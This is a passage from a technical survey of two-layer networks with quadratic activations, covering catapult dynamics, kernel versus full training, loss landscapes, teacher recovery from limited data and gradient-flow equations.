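- Between 2/Θ₀ and 4/Θ₀, the output grows and changes sign at each step. The kernel barely reacts until f² is comparable to m, which takes about log m steps. Since ηΘ is below 4, the kernel then falls. Once ηΘ has dropped below 2, the output shrinks to zero.
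- Above 4/Θ₀, the kernel grows along with the output, and training diverges.

For example, when m = 1,000, f₀ = 1, Θ₀ = 4 and η = 0.75, ηΘ₀ is 3. The loss f²/2 rises from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps and is back below 0.5 after eleven. Meanwhile, ηΘ falls from 3 to about 0.2.

Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, proved that the catapult occurs in a whole class of models that are quadratic in their parameters. Their argument follows the squared length of the parameter vector, ‖θ‖². If doubling all parameters multiplies the output by four, then one step on a single example with label 0 gives

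‖θ_(t+1)‖² = ‖θ_t‖² + ηf_t²(ηΘ_t − 4).

In these models the kernel is at most C‖θ‖² for some constant C. If η is below 4/(C‖θ₀‖²), the weight norm ‖θ‖ shrinks at the first step, which keeps ηΘ below 4 at the next step. The same argument applies at every later step, so the weights and the loss stay bounded. For the quadratic network with fixed weights ±1, the kernel is proportional to the squared length of the part of the weights that this example can change, and the proof covers all learning rates from 2/Θ₀ to 4/Θ₀.

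In general the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Meltzer and Liu trained a model with 1,000 parameters that converged for ηΘ₀ up to 4, although the proof covers only values from 2 to about 2.3. ReLU networks converged at even larger values, up to about ηΘ₀ = 12, in experiments by Lewkowycz and colleagues. Meltzer and Liu also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. When ηΘ₀ was well above 4, its weight norm was larger after training than before, but the network still generalised well. They suggest that this is because more hidden units were inactive. A quadratic network cannot benefit in this way, because a square unit is inactive only when its preactivation is exactly zero.

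Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks*, studied the second-order Taylor model of a two-layer ReLU network. For one training example, they proved that the catapult occurs at step sizes η between 2/Θ₀ and 4/Θ₀, where Θ₀ is the initial kernel, up to small margins that vanish as the width m grows. The loss climbs to at least order m(ηΘ₀ − 2)²/log m before it falls back to order 1. With several one-dimensional inputs, two eigenvalues of the kernel matter, each with its own threshold. In one experiment with thresholds of 0.37 and 0.39, only the larger eigenvalue fell at step sizes between them, and both fell above 0.39. The second derivatives of a Taylor model are constant, so a catapult does not require them to change.

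Zhu and colleagues then compared the test loss of the full network, its second-order model and its linearisation on images, speech and text. At step sizes below the threshold, all three did about equally well. Above it, the linearisation diverged, while the other two reached a lower test loss than at any smaller step size. The result was the same for ReLU, tanh and Swish. These experiments support second-order models as a description of large-step training, but they did not include the square activation.

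### Limits of the catapult result

Training the output weights as well makes the quadratic network cubic in its parameters, and the argument of Meltzer and Liu no longer gives a useful guarantee. The factor ηΘ − 4 becomes ηΘ − 6, but the kernel can now grow as ‖θ‖⁴/m, with the worst case occurring when one unit holds all the weight. For one example with ‖x‖² = d, the argument guarantees convergence only for η below about 1.1/m, whereas the catapult starts at η = 2/7. A leading-order calculation suggests a catapult window similar to the one for fixed output weights. Once the output has grown well beyond its initial value, a step changes the kernel by about (ηf²/m)(276η − 137), which is negative when ηΘ₀ is below about 3.5. This is not a proof, because the calculation breaks down when f² becomes comparable to m.

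The signs of the output weights also matter. If every v_j is +1, the output is never negative and is proportional to the kernel, f = √m Θ/4. For label 0, the equations above then reduce to f_(t+1) = f_t(1 − ηΘ_t/2)², so the loss falls at every step when η is below 4/Θ₀, and no catapult occurs. This network also has no lazy regime. Lazy training requires the number κ defined by Chizat and colleagues to be small, but for one example with label y, κ equals ½|1 − y/f₀| at any width. It is small only if the initial output already nearly matches the label.

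In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) reach the same conclusion for the matrix Σ_k u_k u_kᵀ, which is S with all output weights equal to 1. They find that such symmetric models have no tangent-kernel limit, while models that multiply two different sets of weights do. Du and Lee, as well as Gamarnik and colleagues, use symmetric networks of this kind, so the kernel derived above does not describe how their networks train.

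*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) separates the width of a two-layer linear network from a parameter that sets how lazy its training is. With the two separated, width plays no role in catapults. They occur when training is close to lazy and the step size is slightly too large, and they disappear when feature learning is strong.

Practical networks usually scale the variance of the initial weights by 1/m instead of multiplying the weights by 1/√m. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) finds that the largest stable step size of the two-layer linear model then shrinks as 1/m, even with the catapult. It concludes that catapults alone cannot explain why large step sizes work for wide networks with this scaling.

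## Kernel training compared with full training

With enough examples, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide quadratic network can learn every quadratic form. A network with fewer units than inputs cannot learn all of them, whether it trains lazily or learns features, but the two kinds of training leave different errors. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) calculated both errors in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*.

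They use inputs x with d independent standard Gaussian entries and noiseless labels y = b₀ + xᵀBx, where B is a positive semidefinite matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The amount of data is unlimited, so any remaining error comes from the model and not from a lack of examples. The width m and the dimension d grow together with a fixed ratio ρ = m/d. Ghorbani and colleagues compare three models:

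- Random features: the input weights w_j keep their random initial values, and training adjusts only the m output weights.
- Tangent model: the first-order expansion of the network in its input weights replaces the network. It has md adjustable numbers.
- Full training: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the input weights of the actual network. The output weights stay at 1, and a trainable constant corrects the mean.

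Each model computes xᵀSx plus a constant for some symmetric matrix S. For Gaussian inputs, the variance of xᵀMx is 2‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. With the best constant, the test error is 2‖B − S‖², so the three models differ only in which matrices S they can produce. A predictor that always outputs the mean label has error 2‖B‖². Dividing the test error by this value gives a normalised risk between 0 and 1.

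Two of the three results depend on B only through

τ = Tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²),

the share of ‖B‖² that comes from the multiple of the identity contained in B. It equals 1 when all eigenvalues are the same and 1/d when only one is nonzero. The normalised risks in the limit are:

- Random features: 1 − τρ/(1 + ρ).
- Tangent model: (1 − ρ)²(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ for ρ below 1, and zero from ρ = 1 on.
- Full training: Σ_(i>m) λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i².

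### Random features

The overlap of B with one hidden unit's matrix, w_jᵀBw_j, averages Tr(B)/d, and it varies too little between units to improve the fit much. The best output weights are therefore nearly equal, and S is close to a multiple of M = Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ. If the w_j have length about 1, then Tr(BM) ≈ ρTr(B) and ‖M‖² ≈ m + m²/d, where the second term comes from overlaps between pairs of units. The best multiple of M fits a fraction Tr(BM)²/(‖B‖²‖M‖²) of ‖B‖², which is about τρ/(1 + ρ).

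Random features thus learn only the part of the target proportional to ‖x‖², and even that part needs many units. As ρ grows, the risk falls toward 1 − τ. When the matrix has trace zero, the formula predicts that random features learn nothing. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) reports this result in simulations with the target x₁² + … − x_d², where the squares of the first half of the inputs have plus signs and the rest have minus signs. Random features with shifted ReLU units did no better than a constant predictor at dimensions from 20 to 100.

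Choosing better random weights helps only if one already knows the target. If the w_j have covariance Γ, the risk at large ρ tends to

1 − Tr(ΓB)²/(‖Γ‖²‖B‖²),

which is zero only when Γ is proportional to B. Even with this ideal choice, the risk at finite ρ is τ/(τ + ρ), so it falls slowly.

The theorem for random features also covers other nonlinear activations. If the activation's second Hermite coefficient is nonzero, the limit at large ρ is the same as for the quadratic activation. If the coefficient is zero, as for tanh, random features without bias learn nothing about a quadratic target at any ρ.

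### The tangent model

Moving w_j by a small vector u_j changes (w_j·x)² by about 2(w_j·x)(u_j·x). The tangent model can therefore reach the matrices

S = Σ_j (w_j u_jᵀ + u_j w_jᵀ),

with the u_j free and the w_j fixed. Suppose m is below d, and rotate the coordinates so that the initial weights span the first m axes. S can then take any symmetric values in the first m rows and columns, but the remaining block of size (d − m) × (d − m) must be zero. The model fits all of B except this block, which describes how the target varies along directions orthogonal to every initial weight vector.

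The block contains a fraction (1 − ρ)² of all entries, so on average the model misses that fraction of the trace-free part of B. The identity part lies entirely on the diagonal, and the block contains a fraction 1 − ρ of the diagonal. Adding the two fractions, weighted by 1 − τ and τ respectively, gives the formula.

Chizat and colleagues point out that the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights is the random-features kernel. For the quadratic activation, including the output layer would not enlarge the tangent model, because setting u_j = w_j/2 already gives w_j w_jᵀ, so the tangent model can represent everything that random features can.

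### Full training

By the Eckart–Young theorem, the positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most m closest to B keeps B's m largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors and drops the rest. This leaves a test error of 2Σ_(i>m) λ_i².

Ghorbani and colleagues proved that SGD reaches this minimum from almost any random start. Each step uses a fresh example, and for small step sizes the weights follow gradient flow on the expected loss. At a stationary point, S agrees with B on some eigendirections and is zero on the rest. If S matches a smaller eigenvalue but omits a larger one, turning a unit towards the missing direction lowers the loss. Every stationary point that is not a global minimum therefore has a direction of descent, and training from a random start almost surely avoids it. The theorem takes the step size to zero before the training time goes to infinity, so it does not bound the number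 of examples SGD needs.

The full network outperforms the tangent model even though it has no more degrees of freedom. For m ≤ d, the matrices that the tangent model can reach form a space of dimension md − m(m − 1)/2, the same as the dimension of the set of rank-m matrices. The tangent model is limited to the flat space that touches this curved set at the random starting point, whereas training moves the full network along the set to the part nearest B.

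The advantage of full training over kernel training depends on the eigenvalues of the target matrix B. If they are all equal, the fully trained network and the tangent model both have risk 1 − ρ, since a random subspace is as good as any other. If B has rank one, a single trained unit fits it exactly, while a tangent model with m = d/2 has a risk of about 0.25.

### A worked example

Ghorbani and colleagues drew the eigenvalues of B from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average of λ is then 1 and the average of λ² is 2, so τ = 1/2. At ρ = 0.5, the random-features risk is 1 − ½ · (0.5/1.5) = 0.83, and the tangent risk is 0.25 · ½ + 0.5 · ½ = 0.375. The fully trained network drops the smaller half of the eigenvalues, those below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which contain only 3.3% of the sum of squares. For other widths the formulas give:

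| ρ = m/d | Random features | Tangent model | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.375 | 0.033 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with d = 450 and widths from 45 to 4,500, the same range of ρ as in the table. They trained the tangent model and the full network for 200,000 SGD steps with 100 examples per step. The resulting 20 million examples amount to nearly 200 for each of the 101,475 independent entries of B, so the setting is close to unlimited data. They fitted the random-features model directly, using 500,000 examples, and measured all test errors on 10,000 new inputs. The results agreed closely with the formulas for all three models. For each trained model they reported results for the step size that fitted best, which is reasonable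 here because the aim was to find the lowest error the model can reach.

### Classifying a mixture of Gaussians

The second problem in the same paper is classification. The labels are +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance I − Δ for one class and I + Δ for the other. The entries of Δ shrink as 1/√d, which keeps the classes distinguishable but overlapping. The loss is still squared error, and always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

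All three results can be written as 1/(1 + s‖Δ‖²/2), where s is the share of ‖Δ‖² that the model fits. This share is 1 minus the normalised risk from the quadratic problem, with Δ in place of B. (The paper's summary formula for random features has 1 + 2ρ where its own theorem gives 1 + ρ.)

In the simulations, the diagonal entries of Δ were 2/√d, 1.5/√d or 1/√d with equal probability. At ρ = 0.5 the formulas give risks of 0.73 for random features, 0.62 for the tangent model and 0.54 for the best full network. The models rank in the same order as before, but the differences are smaller because the eigenvalues are similar in size. Above m = d, the tangent model and the best full network reach 0.45. No quadratic network reaches the lowest possible risk, since the optimal prediction is the tanh of a quadratic function. For this problem, Ghorbani and colleagues proved what the best network of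 each width achieves, but not that SGD finds it.

*Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (2026) extends the comparison of widths to the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification. For labels from a positive semidefinite quadratic teacher, it proves a lower bound on the loss of every predictor that receives at most m linear combinations of the input, which includes every quadratic network of width m. As in the formula for full training, the bound depends on the part of the signal that remains after removing the teacher's m largest eigendirections.

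### Wider networks and higher-degree targets

The gap between the tangent model and full training closes at m = d, where the initial weights span the whole input space. This is partly because the target is quadratic, and quadratic functions are the easiest for the tangent model among those that random features cannot learn.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks* covers general targets with inputs on a sphere. For widths between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either end, random features fit only the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ to the target, while the tangent model fits the best one of degree ℓ + 1. The tangent model gains the extra degree because it has md parameters, and the two models do equally well when their parameter counts match. With m proportional to d, the tangent model therefore misses the whole cubic part of a target, however large the fixed ratio ρ.

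This theorem does not cover the square activation, whose output has no cubic part. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the theorem with shifted ReLU units on the target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i), at d = 30 and d = 50. The tangent model did no better than a constant. A network whose weights pointed along the coordinate axes had a much lower error. Ghorbani and colleagues chose those weights using knowledge of the target, so the result shows that a good network exists but not that training finds it.

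Gradient descent on one unit efficiently learns a target consisting of a single hidden unit, while linearised models whose width is polynomial in d keep a nonzero error if the activation is not a polynomial. Yehudai and Shamir, in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), proved a bound that holds even for widths exponential in d, provided the coefficients are not too large. In their version, an adversary picks the target unit after seeing the random weights, whereas the bound of Ghorbani and colleagues applies to any fixed target.

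Later proofs cover many more targets. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) lists computational advantages of feature learning for parities of a few inputs, "staircase" functions, which build up from simpler terms, and functions of a few unknown directions in Gaussian data. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) compares the tangent kernel with the best possible method instead of a particular network. It constructs a target that is a simple composition of functions but very rough as measured by the kernel, and proves that the kernel does exponentially worse than the optimum. This is a stronger result about the kernel, but it does not imply that gradient descent on a network comes close to the optimum.

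### Limited data

The methods also differ when data is limited. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that on the sphere, with fewer than about d² examples, a method with a rotation-invariant kernel can fit at most a linear function. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, so training with it takes about d² examples to learn a quadratic target, even if the teacher has only one hidden unit.

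SGD can need far fewer examples than kernel training. Ben Arous and colleagues studied a quadratic teacher with r < d units, whose eigenvalues fall as j^(−α). If α is above 1/2, about d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. If α is below 1/2, about d·r^(1+α) are enough. With this many examples, the risk of a student of width m comes close to the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues it has no units for, the value Ghorbani and colleagues found for unlimited data. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that d·r examples would be enough when α is below 1/2.

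The proof is for a modified algorithm that keeps the student's weight vectors orthonormal during SGD, then sets their lengths using about m² more examples. Ben Arous and colleagues expect ordinary SGD to behave the same way, and their simulation with d = 3,200 supports this.

With limited data, the advantage of full training also extends to widths above d, where it disappears for unlimited data. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed networks with m ≥ d trained on noisy labels with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For eigenvalues that fall as i^(−γ) with γ above 1/2, and n between d and d², the best choice of penalty gives a test error that falls as

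(d/n)^(1 − 1/(2γ)).

For γ = 1 this is √(d/n). In the same range, the kernel learns almost nothing about this target. *The Nuclear Route* attributes the difference to weight decay on W, which amounts to a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Unlike the kernel's norm, this penalty favours low-rank matrices.

With unlimited data, adding units below m = d can only reduce the error, but it can increase the error when data is limited. Girardin and colleagues found that with noisy labels, weak weight decay and n between d and d², the error falls as m^(1−2γ) until m is about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), then grows like md/n because the additional units fit noise. For γ = 1 and n = 100d, the best width is ten units, up to a constant factor. The best width achieves the same rate as the best weight decay.

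Neither of these rates has a full proof. Defilippis and colleagues extend equations beyond the range where they are known to hold, and Girardin and colleagues also rely on a method from statistical physics for the rank constraint. Both groups report close agreement with numerical experiments, which Girardin and colleagues ran at d = 400 and with widths down to a single unit.

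## Loss landscape and recovery from limited data

With unlimited Gaussian data, SGD on a two-layer quadratic network reaches the best function the network's width allows. With only n examples, gradient descent can stop at a spurious minimum, or it can fit every label and still compute a different function from the teacher.

### Convex in S but not in the weights

Fix the output weights a_j and train only the input weights. The output xᵀSx is the sum of the entries of S, each multiplied by the matching entry of xxᵀ, so it is linear in S. The loss

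L = ½ Σ_μ (x_μᵀSx_μ − y_μ)²

is therefore a convex quadratic function of S. It is not convex in W. With one input x = 1, one unit, output weight 1 and label 1, the loss is ½(w² − 1)², which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a hump between them. As a function of S it is ½(S − 1)², which has one minimum.

Training is thus a matrix-factorisation problem. It is the matrix sensing problem described earlier, with x_μx_μᵀ as the measurement matrices, except that gradient descent adjusts the factors w_j instead of S.

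Let e_μ = f(x_μ) − y_μ be the error on example μ. The gradient of L with respect to S is

G = Σ_μ e_μ x_μx_μᵀ.

If G = 0, S minimises the loss over all symmetric matrices. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w_j is 2a_j G w_j, so training can stall wherever G w_j = 0 for every unit, even if G is not zero.

### Why extra width removes spurious minima

Let m ≥ d and let every a_j equal 1, so that S = WᵀW is positive semidefinite. At a second-order stationary point, the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. Every local minimum is such a point.

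If the vectors w_j span the input space, then G w_j = 0 for all j implies G = 0, and the point is a global minimum.

If the rows of W do not span ℝᵈ, they are linearly dependent, since m ≥ d. A rotation of the hidden units can then make one unit's weights zero without changing S. Giving that unit the weights tb, for a small t and any direction b, changes S to S + t²bbᵀ and the loss by t² bᵀGb plus a term of order t⁴. Since there is no negative curvature, bᵀGb ≥ 0 for every b, so G is positive semidefinite.

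Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The condition G w_j = 0 gives ⟨G, S⟩ = Σ_j w_jᵀGw_j = 0. By convexity, every positive semidefinite S′ satisfies

L(S′) − L(S) ≥ ⟨G, S′ − S⟩ = ⟨G, S′⟩ ≥ 0.

The rank-deficient point is therefore also a global minimum.

A spare unit can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle point. Take the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and a teacher with one unit and weights (1, 1), so all three labels are 1. A one-unit student with weights (1, −1) outputs 1, 1 and 0, and its loss is ½. Moving its weights by a small vector u changes the loss by about 2(u₁² + u₂²) − ¼(u₁ + u₂)², which is positive for any nonzero u, so this is a spurious minimum. Adding a second unit with weights (t, t) changes the loss to ½ − t² + (3/2)t⁴, which is below ½ for small nonzero t.

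### The landscape theorems

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, proved a version of this result for arbitrary inputs and labels. It requires at least d positive and d negative output weights, so m ≥ 2d. If neither group of units spans the input space, each has a spare unit. The spare unit with a positive output weight gives bᵀGb ≥ 0 for every b, and the one with a negative output weight gives bᵀGb ≤ 0, so G = 0. The loss therefore has no spurious minima, and every saddle point has a direction of negative curvature, which lets gradient descent from a random start avoid it.

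For almost all inputs, the global minimum also has zero loss when n is between d and a constant times d². In this range the matrices x_μx_μᵀ are linearly independent, so G = 0 implies that every error e_μ is zero. A network this wide can therefore fit random labels.

A second theorem in the same paper assumes that the teacher's weights span the input space and that the output weights of teacher and student all have the same sign. In this case, m ≥ d is enough. For Gaussian inputs, m > d and n between about d log d and d², Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also bound the loss at points that only approximately satisfy the conditions for a minimum. Known algorithms find such points in polynomial time.

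Their experiments suggest that much narrower networks often train well. With d = 20 and n = 100, they ran gradient descent from ten random starts for each teacher and counted the teacher as a success if all ten runs reached a global minimum. The success rate passed one half at about 5.5 hidden units, whereas the theorem requires 20. Ten starts can miss a rare bad minimum, so the experiments are evidence about typical training but don't rule out bad minima.

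Du and Lee extended the result for m ≥ d to every smooth convex loss, with or without weight decay. Weight decay penalises ‖W‖², which equals tr S and so is linear in S, and the same argument applies.

Du and Lee also found a condition that allows m < d, namely m(m + 1)/2 > n, or roughly m ≥ √(2n). For 784 inputs and 10,000 examples, it requires 141 units instead of 784. The proof is by dimension counting. If the m weight vectors are independent, stationarity requires G to vanish on an m-dimensional space, which imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions. G depends on only n errors, so when n is less than m(m + 1)/2, these conditions can hold only by coincidence. Du and Lee exclude such coincidences by adding a tiny random term ⟨C, WᵀW⟩ to the loss, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix. Every second-order stationary point is then rank-deficient and has a spare unit. The theorem applies only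 to this perturbed loss, whose minimum is close to that of the original. The original loss could still have spurious minima.

Du and Lee also showed that if weight decay keeps ‖W‖ below M, the inputs are Gaussian and n is at least d log d, then the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most M²√(d/n), up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the width m or require the labels to come from a teacher. If m₀ units, each with a weight vector of length at most ρ, can solve the task, about d·m₀²ρ⁴/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap between test and training loss below ε. The bound assumes a Lipschitz loss such as the logistic loss, and the squared error is Lipschitz only while the outputs and labels stay bounded.

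### When the data determine the teacher

Zero training loss does not guarantee that the student has learned the teacher's function. If a student with matrix S fits all the labels of a teacher with matrix S*, then x_μᵀ(S − S*)x_μ = 0 for every example. Gamarnik and colleagues proved that this forces S = S* if the matrices x_μx_μᵀ span the space of symmetric matrices. Spanning takes at least d(d + 1)/2 examples, and that many random inputs from a continuous distribution are enough with probability one. One can check this condition before training, and it doesn't depend on the student's width. When it holds, even a student far wider than the teacher computes the teacher's function once it fits the labels.

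In the example with three inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine only the diagonal of S, and (½, ½) determines the remaining entry.

If the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ formed from the training inputs do not span the space of symmetric d × d matrices and the teacher has rank d, some student of width d or more fits every label but computes a different function. For Gaussian inputs, Gamarnik and colleagues show that its mean squared test error can be at least 2λ_min², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the teacher's matrix S*. They point out that the teacher theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees zero training loss only for sample sizes below d(d + 1)/2, where zero training loss does not guarantee a low test error.

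The same paper shows that gradient descent can avoid rank-deficient weights. With unlimited Gaussian data and a rank-d teacher, the lowest mean squared error of any rank-deficient student is between 2λ_min² and 3λ_min². With finite data, the training error of such students stays above about λ_min² with high probability if n exceeds a certain power of d. Every full-rank stationary point is a global minimum, so gradient descent converges to zero loss if it starts below this lower bound on the training error and its steps are small enough for the loss to keep falling. For a random teacher with more than a constant times d² units, S* is close to a multiple of the identity, and starting at S = mI puts the student below the bound.

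The proof that gradient descent approximately recovers S* assumes n above d¹⁸, although Gamarnik and colleagues say this could probably be improved. The barrier also disappears when the teacher has fewer than d units, because λ_min is then zero.

### Small initial weights favour low rank

A teacher with m* < d units has only about d·m* free parameters, so it might be recoverable from far fewer than d(d + 1)/2 examples. When many matrices fit the data, recovery depends on which one training finds.

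Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent from small weights selects the low-rank solution. They first considered measurements ⟨A_μ, S⟩ for random Gaussian matrices A_μ, with a student that has d units and an initial weight matrix equal to α times an orthogonal matrix. About d·m*² measurements, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the student to recover S* with a squared error at most of order α√d.

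With unlimited measurements, a step of size η multiplies the weights by

I − η(S − S*).

While S is small, the weights along an eigenvector of S* with eigenvalue λ grow by a factor of about 1 + ηλ per step. In directions that the teacher does not use, the weights grow only because of noise from limited measurements, and slowly enough that the student fits the data first. S therefore stays close to rank m* throughout, and a modest number of Gaussian measurements is enough to estimate the size of every low-rank matrix accurately.

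Quadratic networks need a modified algorithm. For Gaussian inputs and a symmetric matrix X, the average of (xᵀXx)xxᵀ is 2X + tr(X)I, and the extra term tr(X)I pushes the weights equally in all directions, including the wrong ones. Li and colleagues cancel this term by rescaling the weights after every step, which requires tr S*, estimated from the average label. They also discard examples on which the student's output is very large. For this modified algorithm, they prove recovery from about d·m*⁵κ⁶ examples, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S*. They say that the dependence on m* is probably loose, and they did not analyse ordinary gradient descent.

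In simulations of matrix sensing with m* = 5 and 5d·m* measurements, the gap between training and test error depended strongly on the starting scale α. From α = 1, the relative training error fell below 10⁻⁴ while the test error stayed around 10⁻¹. The gap narrowed as α decreased. The factorisation also mattered. Gradient descent on S directly, with a projection back to positive semidefinite matrices after each step, recovered a rank-one teacher much less accurately than gradient descent on the factors did from the same number of measurements.

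### The threshold for narrow teachers

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied how many examples are needed to determine a narrow teacher when the student has m ≥ d units and equal positive output weights. In this setting, gradient flow from a random start always reaches zero training loss, so any failure to recover the teacher occurs because other solutions also have zero training loss. They call these spurious minima, although they are global minima of the training loss.

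S must be positive semidefinite, and this rules out many alternatives. If the teacher is zero, every label is zero, and xᵀSx = 0 implies Sx = 0 for such a matrix. So d independent inputs force S = 0, and the restriction has saved d(d − 1)/2 examples. For a teacher with m* < d units, the same saving applies in the d − m* directions that the teacher ignores. Subtracting it from d(d + 1)/2 gives the threshold

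n_c = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2.

For d = 8, a symmetric matrix has 36 independent entries. The output of a teacher with one unit (m* = 1) does not depend on seven directions, which reduces the number of examples needed by 7 · 6/2 = 21, so n_c = 36 − 21 = 15. The formula gives the same value, 8 · 2 − 1 = 15. Teachers with two and four units need 21 and 30 examples, and a teacher with seven or more units needs 36.

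This count is a heuristic. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues give a proof only for m* = 1 as d grows, where the threshold is 2d. A second solution can exist only if all the inputs, after some sign changes, lie on the surface of an elliptical cone, so that none lies inside the cone spanned by the others. A classical result on random cones implies that some inputs violate this second condition once n exceeds 2d. Below 2d, the proof relies on the converse, that a second solution exists whenever no input lies inside the cone spanned by the others. But vectors can meet this condition without lying on a common elliptical cone, as six such vectors in three dimensions usually do. Above 2d, the theorem guarantees only a positive probability that the teacher is the unique solution.

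The experimental support for the formula is better. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran gradient descent at d = 4, 8 and 16 for teachers of various widths. Training time grows as a power law as n approaches the threshold from above, so they could extrapolate the threshold from successful runs, and their estimates agreed with the formula. In a separate test with m* = 1, they connected the student to the teacher by a chain of 100 networks and let the chain settle onto a path of low training loss. They did this for d = 4, 6 and 8 with n = 8, 12, 16 and 20 examples. The paths had a stretch with zero training loss and nonzero test loss until n reached about 2d − 1.

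For m* = 1 the task is phase retrieval, the recovery of a vector from the squares of its projections. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite simulations in which gradient descent on a one-unit student needed about 7d examples, so the wider student learns the same function from fewer than a third as many. A specialised message-passing algorithm needs fewer still, about 1.13d.

The threshold seems to conflict with one of the results on small initial weights. In a run by Li and colleagues with d = 100, m* = 5 and 2,500 examples, SGD started from the identity matrix reached a training error of 10⁻⁷ but a large test error. The formula gives n_c = 585 for this case, so the student should have found the teacher from any starting point. Li and colleagues introduce the run as a quadratic network, but they may have used Gaussian measurement matrices, as their general description of the simulations implies.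 That would explain the conflict, because Gaussian matrices average to zero and so do not limit the trace of S. With network inputs, the average label estimates tr S, and a limit on the trace of a positive semidefinite matrix favours low rank.

For networks with positive output weights, small initial weights are probably less important than the matrix-sensing simulations suggest. If a network instead has at least d output weights of each sign, S can be any symmetric matrix, and at least d(d + 1)/2 examples are needed to determine it from the data alone. Learning a narrow teacher from fewer examples requires a preference for low rank, which can come from the initialization or a penalty.

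### ReLU networks

ReLU networks have spurious minima even in a very favourable setting. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied student and teacher networks of the form Σ_j max(0, w_j·x), with standard Gaussian inputs and orthonormal teacher weights. They gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist for networks of 6 to 20 units, however large the input dimension. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in a spurious minimum, and did so more often in larger networks. The earlier result of Ghorbani and colleagues shows that the quadratic version of this problem has no spurious minima at any width.

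Part of the proof for quadratic activations also works for ReLU. Suppose a ReLU network with positive output weights is at a local minimum and one of its units has zero weights. Giving that unit the weights tb, with t > 0, changes the loss by t Σ_μ e_μ max(0, b·x_μ) to first order, so this sum cannot be negative for any b. The errors are also orthogonal to the network's outputs, because rescaling all the weights cannot lower the loss. Since the loss is convex in the outputs, the minimum is global, as in the quadratic case.

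The step that creates the spare unit has no ReLU counterpart. In a quadratic network, any d + 1 weight vectors are linearly dependent, and a rotation turns this dependence into a unit with zero weights without changing the function. Rotating ReLU units changes the function, so a ReLU network of any width can have all its units in use. The full-rank case doesn't carry over either, because d independent weight vectors are enough to force G = 0 in a quadratic network, but ReLU networks have no corresponding d × d matrix.

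Extra width still helps ReLU networks in practice. Safran and Shamir found that a few additional units made spurious minima much rarer. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this by analysing infinite families of spurious minima with particular symmetries. In one family, the weights stay the same when the same permutation is applied to the units and the inputs. Adding one unit turns these minima into saddle points, and adding two does the same for the other families in the paper. The theorem covers these symmetric minima, whereas the quadratic argument covers every minimum.

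Experiments with softplus show a similar benefit. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained networks with d = 10 on 100 examples from a teacher, and every run reached a global minimum once the network had at least 13 units. But for softplus, tanh and the sigmoid, they proved convergence only from starting weights close to the teacher's.

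## Order and speed of learning under gradient descent

The landscape theorems describe where training can end. For Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, one can also track a quadratic network throughout training, because the matrix S then obeys a closed differential equation.

### A closed equation for S

Take a two-layer network whose output weights all equal 1, so that S = Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ, and add a trainable constant to its output. The teacher computes xᵀBx plus a constant, with B positive semidefinite. If the student's constant always has its best value, the mean squared error is 2‖B − S‖², as in the calculation of Ghorbani and colleagues. Its gradient with respect to S is 4(S − B), so the gradient with respect to w_j is 8(S − B)w_j, and under gradient flow

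dw_j/dt = 8(B − S)w_j.

Every unit follows the same rule, and the matrix in it depends only on S and B. Differentiating S = Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ therefore gives

dS/dt = 8(BS + SB − 2S²).

This is a matrix Riccati equation, and it has an explicit solution for any starting matrix S₀:

S(t) = e^(8Bt) S₀ [I + 16 (∫₀ᵗ e^(16Bu) du) S₀]⁻¹ e^(8Bt).

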